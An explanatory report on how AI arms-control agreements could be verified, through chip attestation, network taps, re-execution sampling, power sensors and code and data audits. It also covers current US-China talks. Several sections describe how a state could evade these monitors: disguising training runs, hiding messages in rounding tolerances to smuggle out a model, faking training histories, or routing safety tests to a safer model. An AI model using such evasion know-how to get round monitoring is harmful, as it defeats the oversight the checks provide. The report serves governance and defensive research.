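# Automated verification and human inspection in monitoring AI arms-control agreements

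## What is checked under an AI agreement, and who checks it?

Arms-control agreements limit what states may build, keep or do with a weapon or a dangerous technology. The best-known ones deal with objects, such as missiles, warheads and stocks of chemicals. Researchers and some governments now discuss similar limits on artificial intelligence, such as a ceiling on the size of new AI systems, compulsory safety tests before release, or a rule that keeps a human in charge of military decisions. A state that gives something up under such a limit will want to know that its rival has done the same. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process that lets the parties to an agreement assess one another's compliance. They point to the last years of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of deals that the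 superpowers could realistically make and helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

### What a visitor to a data centre can see

Modern AI runs on AI chips, which are processors that perform enormous numbers of multiplications at once. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of them in racks, cabled together so that they can work on one problem. The chips are mainly used for training and inference. Training produces a model by feeding in a vast body of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the outputs improve. Inference uses the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. A single training or inference job is called a workload.

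Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Even 10,000 fast chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach that limit. This is why proposals concentrate on large installations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes universities, small firms and hobbyists.

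An inspector in a data center can count the racks and read the server labels, but these don't show which workload is running. The same chip performs the same kind of multiplication for a weather forecast, a customer-service chatbot or a model that the treaty forbids. The difference is in the contents of the chip's memory, which change too fast for anyone to watch. Asking the operator to display the running program provides little evidence, because the operator's own software controls what appears on the screen.

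Harack and colleagues find that satellite images and intelligence work can show in broad terms what another state is investing in chips and electric power, but can't give a reliable view of the computations themselves. The state being monitored therefore has to help. They propose basing that help on the hardware, because chips are physical objects that stay in one place and are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other two ingredients of AI.

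### The Prover, the Verifier and what passes between them

The Prover is the state or company that must show it is complying, and the Verifier is the state or body that checks. In a treaty between two rivals, each side is usually both.

The process starts with a Declaration, the Prover's own unverified statement of what chips and data centres it has and what workloads it ran on them. A Commitment prevents the Prover from changing that statement later without the Verifier noticing, and does not require the Prover to hand over its models and data.

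Suppose the Prover finishes a training run on 3 March and keeps a file containing the code, the data, the settings and some intermediate copies of the model. The Prover puts this file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters (64 of them in SHA-256, a common choice), and sends the string to the Verifier. The Verifier cannot read anything about the model from the string alone. Changing one comma in the file would produce a completely different string, and the function is designed so that no computer can find a second file that gives the same string. In September, the Verifier asks about the March run. The Prover opens the file in a protected setting, where it is hashed again. If the new string matches the one from March, this indicates that the file has not changed.

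A match proves that this is the file the Prover committed to in March, but not that the file was accurate, since a Prover can commit to an invented record as easily as to a true one. Other evidence has to show that the record is true, such as sensor data or the results of running part of the job again. If the file held only a number, such as the count of chips at a site, the Verifier could discover it by hashing every plausible number until one matched. To prevent this, the Prover adds a long random string to the file before hashing it.

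An Attestation ties a statement to a particular machine. Usually, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it is loading and signs the hash with that key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The Verifier then has good reason to think that a genuine chip loaded exactly this software. However, the software may do something other than what the Prover says, and the check is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that relies on features inside the chip.

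The two tools can work together. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes hardware that produces Commitments while the Prover's work is running, in a way the Verifier has reason to trust. Later, the Prover brings the real data to a Neutral data centre, which both sides oversee. The Commitments show that it is the same data, and agreed tests then run on it without exposing it.

### Four things to verify

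Baker and colleagues break the problem into four subgoals. The table lists each subgoal with a sample rule and a breach it should catch. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the Verifier must establish | Sample rule | Sample breach |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran as claimed | No training run may exceed 10^26 operations | The Prover declares a run at half its true size |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | Developers must test new frontier models for help with weapons of mass destruction, and deal with unmanageable risks, before mass release | A model goes into wide use after failing the test |
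| Known data centres do nothing undeclared | The Prover must declare every large workload at its registered sites | Registered chips carry out a training run that appears in no Declaration |
| No large data centre is hidden | The Prover must register every site with more than 1,000 AI chips | An unregistered site trains models in secret |

None of these checks is worth much alone. Even a perfect check of declared training runs would miss a run that the Prover left out, and a full account of every known building would miss an unknown one. Similarly, a good safety test result is meaningless unless the tested model is the one in service. Baker and colleagues observe that, whatever the rule, much of the work is establishing which models, data and code the Prover used. The Verifier can then run whatever tests the agreement calls for.

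The Verifier can test a Declaration, but no single visit or measurement can confirm that a large territory contains no secret data centre. How hard it is to search for hidden sites depends on whether small data centres matter, and the two main studies treat this question differently. Baker and colleagues focus on large-scale activity, including big, scattered collections of chips, and leave smaller-scale activity outside the rules. As a deliberate worst case, Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread the training of a large model over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly raise what a given amount of computing can achieve. On those assumptions, small data centres matter too, and a limit of 10^26 operations may eventually permit models far more capable than its drafters had in mind.

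No Verifier can solve that last difficulty. A state might prove beyond doubt that it stayed under the ceiling, even if the ceiling was set at the wrong level. Baker and colleagues treat choosing technical rules that actually serve a policy aim as a separate, open problem.

### Which tasks fall to machines and which to people

People or machines have to collect evidence, compare it with the Declaration, judge whether the Prover is complying, and decide how to respond. Machines are much better suited to some of these tasks than to others.

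Automated systems and people can both collect evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, and they think each could verify compliance alone if states built it out fully. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The hardware layers should provide more detailed evidence, but a determined state could probably evade them until much more research and construction is done. States could set up the human layers much sooner, but the results are harder to predict because they depend on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal those employees are and how well they lie.

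Secrecy is the strongest reason to prefer a machine at this stage. Harack points out that a human inspector observes a great deal and can recall it later, whereas both sides can examine every byte of a program to confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires. No comparable guarantee exists for a person. However, a program that reports only what it was designed to report will miss an unusual cable or a nervous engineer that an experienced inspector might notice.

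Comparison mostly consists of checking records, such as whether the hash matches and whether the declared workloads add up to what the chips could have done in the period. A program does these checks faster than a person and gives both sides the same answer, provided they have agreed on the program beforehand.

Some questions about compliance require judgement as well as calculation. If the declared work comes to four per cent less than the chips could have performed, the gap might be due to broken chips, idle time, a badly calibrated power meter or a small secret workload. The sample rule about weapons of mass destruction also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which risks are "unmanageable". An outright refusal to cooperate must be interpreted too. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a breach of procedure, and that the other parties could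 presume it hides a real violation, as already happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

Governments decide how to respond to what monitoring finds. They may ask a question, demand a visit, complain in public or stop honouring their own side of the agreement, and how sure they want to be before doing so is a political matter. A chip feature that reports on a workload might also be able to stop it, which would combine monitoring with enforcement. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such mechanisms and suggest, as one safeguard, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

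### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have come closest to a bilateral arrangement on AI, and so far they have agreed to talk. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). It did produce a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a plan for a channel through which each side can report AI incidents to the other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

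Progress since then has been slow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue in September, and the two governments set the next for 27 November, according to UDN's Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Yet days before the Shenzhen meeting the incident channel was still not operating, and senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even if the channel worked, it would only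 be a means of warning, because the side that has the incident decides whether to report it and nothing in the published plan lets the other side check.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The governments would still have to settle which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *Trump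 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

A promise about who takes the decision in a command post is also an awkward rule to start with, because it is hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate how verifiable several kinds of agreement are today and would be after five years of serious effort. Rules on computing in data centres go from "no" to "yes", but rules on AI-enabled weapons only go from "very limited" to "limited", because the devices move about and armies guard their workings closely. Checking decisions in a command post raises much the same problem of secrecy, and counting chips would not help with it.

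Other initiatives are even looser. In September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment objects in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire) that such words are unfalsifiable and that the text imposes no legal obligations. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek agreement on a proposed "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

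Some inspection powers exist within countries. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, although the rules don't give outside evaluators an ongoing presence in a laboratory while a model is being trained. But as far as the public record shows, no AI agreement in force gives one country the right to inspect another's data centres, chips or models.

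## What can instruments and chips show about the computing that was done?

A Declaration might list forty training runs and a year of chatbot traffic, with a size and a date for each. To test it, the Verifier needs evidence beyond the Prover's own account. Instruments can collect that evidence inside the chips, on data cables, or on power cables. An instrument closer to the computation can record more of it, but the Verifier then has to trust more of the Prover's equipment.

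### Counters inside the chip

AI chips already contain counters. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, counts its operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic with other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). With a trustworthy copy of those counts, the Verifier could check compliance with a rule such as the 10^26 limit almost directly, by adding up the operations across a whole cluster. An Attestation of the software on each chip would then link the total to a particular program. Baker and colleagues expect that on-chip features could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any layer.

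Even coarse readings can show whether a chip is training an AI model. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine models of GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip). They took nine built-in readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones, identified whether a chip was training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. The researchers then spent five rounds trying to evade it with 20 families of disguise. When tested on families it had not learned from, the classifier still detected training at least 90% of the time for 15 of the 20, but only 43% of the time for the hardest.

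These figures mean little if the Prover can alter the readings. On today's chips, the Prover's own software collects the counter readings and passes them on. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this software could report values that nobody measured, or replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume extra hardware that stops the operator from switching off the readings, changing them or feeding in false ones. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for on-chip metering against a determined adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging.

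Ansari describes two stronger designs. One scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block counts down an allowance of operations and needs a new licence when it runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be exposed on its surface. The other design seals a separate processor into an enclosure with the AI chip, where it checks every instruction and data transfer. A single enclosure is easier to protect, but security then depends entirely on that one processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

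Ansari finds no working prototype of on-chip metering for governance. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to put enough of the new chips into use. If work began in 2027, enough chips would be in use between about 2032 and 2035. States that want evidence sooner will have to attach something to the chips they already have.

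### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent plan for a network tap. A "Secure Gateway Device" sits at the boundary of the data centre and is the only route between the chips and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic in small groups of packets (the parcels in which networks send data) and passes only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the packets. The hashes are in effect a Commitment to every question that went in and every answer that came out. Months later, the Verifier can pick any hash and require the Prover to produce the matching data in a protected facility.

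Each side has reason to distrust such a device. The Prover fears that it will send secrets to the Verifier along with the hashes. The proposed safeguard is an optical splitter, a passive component that diverts part of the light in a fibre. The splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent.

The Verifier fears that the Prover will smuggle out results in parts of the traffic that nobody hashes, such as packet labels or packet timing. To prevent this, a filter overwrites the labels and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Some label fields have to be random for security reasons, and whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides draw the numbers together. Each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and a fixed formula combines the two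 so that neither side controls the result.

If the device works, the Verifier has a complete record of what crossed the boundary and when, but no record of what happened inside. The Prover could still run undeclared work there, and Cankaya and colleagues aim only to keep the results from leaving. That requires the building to have no other way out for the results, which inspectors would have to establish on site.

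This is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the packet handling in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They argue that similar filtering equipment already runs at full speed elsewhere, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

Taps on the cables between chips could also capture the numbers that the chips exchange during a computation. This would come much closer to showing what the cluster did. Baker and colleagues list the analysis as an unsolved problem, because it would have to show from a very large volume of data that the cluster ran the declared workload and nothing else. The strongest versions of these taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

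### Running samples again

A hash fixes what the Prover claims to have computed. The Verifier can test this claim by having part of the work done again, which is called re-execution. During a training run, developers regularly save intermediate copies of the model. Two successive copies, and the data and settings used between them, make up a segment. A trusted cluster loads the first copy, trains it on the same data, and compares the result with the second copy. For inference, the cluster gives the declared model a logged question and compares its answer with the logged one.

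Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the Verifier takes a random sample. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the Verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the segments is false, a single check misses them with probability 1 − f, and all n checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the segments are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the run, so for the same fraction of false segments, 299 checks are as likely to find one in a run of ten million segments as in a run of ten thousand.

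The formula relies on several assumptions. The Prover must commit to all the segments before learning which ones the Verifier will pick. Every check of a false segment must detect it. If checks detect only half of the false segments tested, the chance of success with 299 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Honest segments must always pass. If one in a thousand fails by accident, an honest Prover has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 299 checks. The method is also poor at finding rare violations. One false segment among 10,000 would escape 299 checks 97% of the time. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to recognise code and data built specifically to pass a partial rerun, and solving it would mean examining the content of that code and data.

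Honestly reported segments can fail because of rounding. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds down to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. AI chips split sums of thousands of terms among many small units, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many users' requests the chip is processing together. In a chatbot, a difference in the last digit can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from that word.

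The Verifier could allow for this by accepting any result that rounding might explain, but a dishonest Prover could use that tolerance to hide messages in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that such messages could carry 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, which adds up to 40 million hidden bits a second. At that rate, the Prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is by far the largest leak left in their design.

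Removing the differences altogether would be better. Many inference systems already produce results identical to the last bit when the chips, software and grouping of requests are the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software whose results don't depend on how requests are grouped, apparently with little loss of speed. The Prover would have to log the software versions, the grouping, the division of work among chips and the random seeds. The Verifier would then need either identical chips or a program that reproduces their rounding exactly. Researchers have built such programs for individual parts of a chip but not yet for a whole inference system.

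### Current and power sensors

Re-execution tests the work that the Prover declared. A sensor on the power supply can also detect undeclared work, and it does not rely on the Prover's software. The Verifier has to trust only the sensor and its position on the cable, which depend on how inspectors install and seal it. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw. Several studies have appeared since then.

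Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's weights.

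They then added 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48–88% under the last, a method that changes few of the weights and surrounds the updates with ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

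A classifier of this kind depends on the Verifier having good examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of an H200 during permitted work, which was inference and idling, and built a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. On the test day, he hid bursts of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, inside declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, although it was built without any examples of training.

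The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The recordings include only about 28 minutes of inference. No alarm went off during those minutes, but the true false-alarm rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

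The reference recordings are the weak point of this method. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, which a Verifier would notice at once. But when he used idling to set the alarm threshold without including it in the model of normal work, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. Small amounts of training in the reference recordings had a similar effect. A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be broken, so Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with known training that resembles the permitted work as closely as possible.

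An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. It went off for non-AI work and for a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model. The experiment used one chip and one small model, whereas a commercial operator would have to record every kind of work it wants to declare.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter could detect where electricity enters the site. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This gives the site's power draw a regular rhythm. Inference has no such shared rhythm because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

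The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so the researchers wrote a program that follows it. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In simulated five-minute power traces, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of the traces that contained no such run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive periods, which reduced false alarms to roughly one honest site in a thousand per day.

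Of the eight disguises tested, only large variations in the amount of work per training step were effective. The best version hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a trial with a small model, this disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

All the power traces came from a mathematical model, since the researchers had no measurements from a real site with many GPUs. Other work with a regular cycle, including some kinds of large-scale inference, can also trigger the detector. A big enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, in which case the Verifier would need a second meter between the battery and the chips.

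### Does the declared work fill the available time?

Undeclared work takes up chips and time even if no sensor recognises it. With compute accounting, the Verifier looks for the missing time by working out how long the declared work should have taken:

chip time needed = declared operations ÷ (peak rate × utilisation)

The peak rate is the chip's maximum speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the work actually achieves, which is well below 100% because chips often wait for data. The Verifier compares the calculated time with the time the known chips had available.

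Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second. Over 30 days, that gives 300,000 chip-days. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 3.46 × 10^19 operations a day, so the whole site can perform about 1.04 × 10^25 in the month. If the Prover declares that much work, the declaration matches this calculation. The table shows the effect of a four-percentage-point error in the Verifier's estimate of utilisation.

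| Situation | True utilisation | Verifier's estimate | Declared operations | Chip-days explained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Prover, correct estimate | 40% | 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | 300,000 | The accounts balance |
| Honest Prover with slow code | 36% | 40% | 9.33 × 10^24 | 270,000 | False alarm over 30,000 chip-days |
| Dishonest Prover, generous estimate | 40% | 36% | 9.33 × 10^24 | 300,000 | 30,000 chip-days of hidden work go unnoticed |

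The Declarations in the last two rows are identical, so a Verifier strict enough to catch the dishonest Prover would also accuse the honest one. A more lenient Verifier would let the dishonest Prover hide about 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the sample treaty limit, but a site ten times as large could hide 10^26 operations, the full limit, in ten months.

Timing some of the declared work on similar chips would help narrow the estimate. However, Baker and colleagues say that predicting the best achievable utilisation is one of the problems that need more research.

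Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies, so a power meter alone cannot show precisely how many operations a chip performed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how many digits the chip uses for each number. Within a single format, the energy still varied by a factor of two, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A Prover can therefore do the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for other work.

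Hidden work has to fit within the energy that the Verifier can't account for and within the chip time that the declared work leaves free. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work needs. With the values measured on the A100, and assuming that the Verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of these two amounts, as a multiple of the chip's capacity:

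2.14h + 0.26 (the energy limit)

2(1 − h) (the time limit)

The energy limit rises with h because more declared work provides more cover. The time limit falls because a busier chip has less time for other work, and it includes a factor of 2 because hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast. The limits meet at h = 0.42, where the meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could have done in the declared format. This is a theoretical maximum. In a practical test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while matching the total energy of an honest run.

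Re-execution would lower the maximum hidden work from 1.16 to 0.34, because the Verifier could measure how much energy the declared work needs. But the Verifier would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and there is no deployable way to check that from outside. Without it, the maximum stays at about 1. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chip's idle power, it falls to 0.059. Busy chips also seem much easier to account for, since under the formula the time limit alone caps hidden work at 0.2 when h = 0.9. These figures all come from single chips and their built-in energy counters. A real meter would also pick up cooling and other losses, which would loosen the bounds.

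### Why an operation count is not a measure of capability

Even a perfect count of operations would not show how capable the resulting model is, because better algorithms keep increasing what can be trained with the same number of operations. If they halved the computing needed for a given model every year, then four years after the treaty was signed, a limit of 10^26 operations would permit models that would have needed 1.6 × 10^27 at signing.

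In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, IT之家's Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A treaty with the sample limit would have allowed them all.

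Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss reflects improvements in training methods, at least for that stage. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said in a personal capacity that loss was a much better basis than computing alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the acceleration in AI research. The comment appears in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

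However, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. In figures that Kaplan compared, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4.5 has a lower, and so better, loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

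Reinforcement learning is also hard to identify with the sensors, because a model in this stage spends much of its time producing answers. The work can therefore look more like inference than the training in most of these experiments did.

Kaplan recommends a combination of measures rather than a single limit on loss. They include capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. These measures require the Verifier to have access to the model or to the people who build it.

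## What can be learned by inspecting the code and data?

A Verifier that re-runs a segment of training and gets the declared result knows that the Prover's code and data produce that result, but not that the code does what the Prover claims. Baker and colleagues give several examples of how code and data can differ from their description. "Training" code might do no training and just copy in finished weights stored in the data file, which re-execution would reproduce perfectly. Useless instructions can make a job look larger than it was, which distorts compute accounting. A chatbot program could pass safety questions to a different, safer model. The Prover could also disguise biological sequences in the data to hide what the model is learning.

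A person or program therefore has to examine the contents. This is in one respect easier than an ordinary search for backdoors, which are hidden functions that a secret trigger activates. A software buyer has to rule out a backdoor for every input the software might ever receive, but the Verifier only needs to know whether something improper happened on the recorded inputs, so it can sample those and check whether any of them activated a backdoor.

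### Requiring training code to have a fixed structure

Nearly all AI training uses some form of gradient descent, a method that improves a model through a long series of small corrections. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting training code only if it has this structure. Slightly simplified, each step of training must fit two equations:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Wᵢ stands for the model's weights at step i, and Xᵢ for the batch of data used in that step. The function f is the model, which turns the batch into outputs (the forward pass). L is the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. ∇ stands for the gradient. The result, gᵢ, contains one number for each weight, showing how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The update rule, u, turns the gradients so far into a correction, and Wᵢ₊₁ is the corrected set of weights.

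For example, a model might have a single weight, 3, by which it multiplies its input. If the input is 1 and the right answer is 5, the model outputs 3 and the loss, the squared error, is 4. The gradient is −4, so raising the weight would reduce the loss. If the update rule multiplies the gradient by −0.1, the correction is 0.4, which raises the weight to 3.4 and reduces the loss to 2.56.

The equations help the Verifier because they limit which data each part of the program can access. The update rule receives only gradients, so it can't copy finished weights out of the data file. The Verifier supplies the code that connects the parts and runs each part in isolation. It can also replace the Prover's gradient calculation with one it knows is correct. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the update rule simple, for instance by requiring that it fit into 10,000 characters of Python. Any remaining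 trick would have to be in the forward pass or the loss function, where the Verifier can concentrate its other checks.

The structure is loose enough to include the common training methods and some kinds of reinforcement learning. Following it may slow the code down, so a Prover might have to submit one version for inspection and another that runs at full speed. The Verifier would then compare their outputs.

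Code with the right structure could still be part of a false training history. A Prover might present pieces of different training runs as one continuous run, and random sampling would probably miss the few places where they join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment. They also recommend choosing the starting weights and the order of the data at random, in a way the Verifier can confirm, so that the Prover can't arrange the data to produce a chosen result. Another test checks for signs that each saved copy of the model has memorised its most recent training data. Researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments. Randomising the data order also doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning.

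Even if all of this works, it shows only that the Prover trained a model by a recognised method. The same two equations describe the training of a translation system and of a model that designs pathogens, which differ mostly in their training data.

### Auditing the data

A simple statistical check counts how often each word or symbol appears. In ordinary English text, "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty. A file of disguised protein sequences would probably have a very different pattern. The Verifier can run this check over an entire dataset with little computation, but a match shows only that the data resemble what the Prover declared. A Prover that knows which statistics the Verifier measures can shape the data to match them.

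The Verifier could also have an existing language model predict the data word by word. Unusually poor predictions would show that the data differ from the model's training data. This method detects subtler oddities than counting does, but it would also flag a legitimate dataset in a rare language or a new scientific field. Baker and colleagues warn that any expectation of what data should look like has to allow for regional differences, unusual uses and innovation.

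Tracing tests the origin of the data instead of its appearance. The Verifier picks documents at random, and the Prover has to show where each one came from. It might point to the document's position in a large public dataset, ask the supplier to confirm the sale, or hand over the program that generated the text. A successful trace makes it less likely that the Prover wrote the data to deceive the Verifier, but every kind of origin has a weakness:

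- Somebody may have planted a message in the public dataset. The Verifier could insist on datasets old enough to make such a plan impractically slow, at some cost to the model's performance.
- A supplier may be helping the Prover. With many suppliers, a whistleblower programme might expose this.
- The program that generated synthetic data may itself be malicious, so somebody has to inspect that as well.

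### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a program behaves in a stated way for every input within a given range, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. An engineer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a fairly small program called a proof checker checks every step.

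In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed formal verification as an option that might severely restrict how developers write code. Proofs have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

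The guarantee applies to 239 entry points, which are places where a test program feeds data into a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds within a mathematical model of a computer that runs one thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. As EconoTimes notes, the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some programs that it could not verify.

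A training job runs huge numbers of threads on thousands of chips at once, which is very different from that model. Proofs of this kind suit the Verifier's own equipment much better, because the software in a network tap is short and the two sides could agree on a specification such as "this device sends out hashes and nothing else".

Neither side has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker could contain bugs, but each side can use a different checker. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written checkers for Lean, a popular proof language, in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.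 Even enormous proofs are practical to check, since Lean's developers checked a mathematical proof of about 17 million lines in only a day in November 2026.

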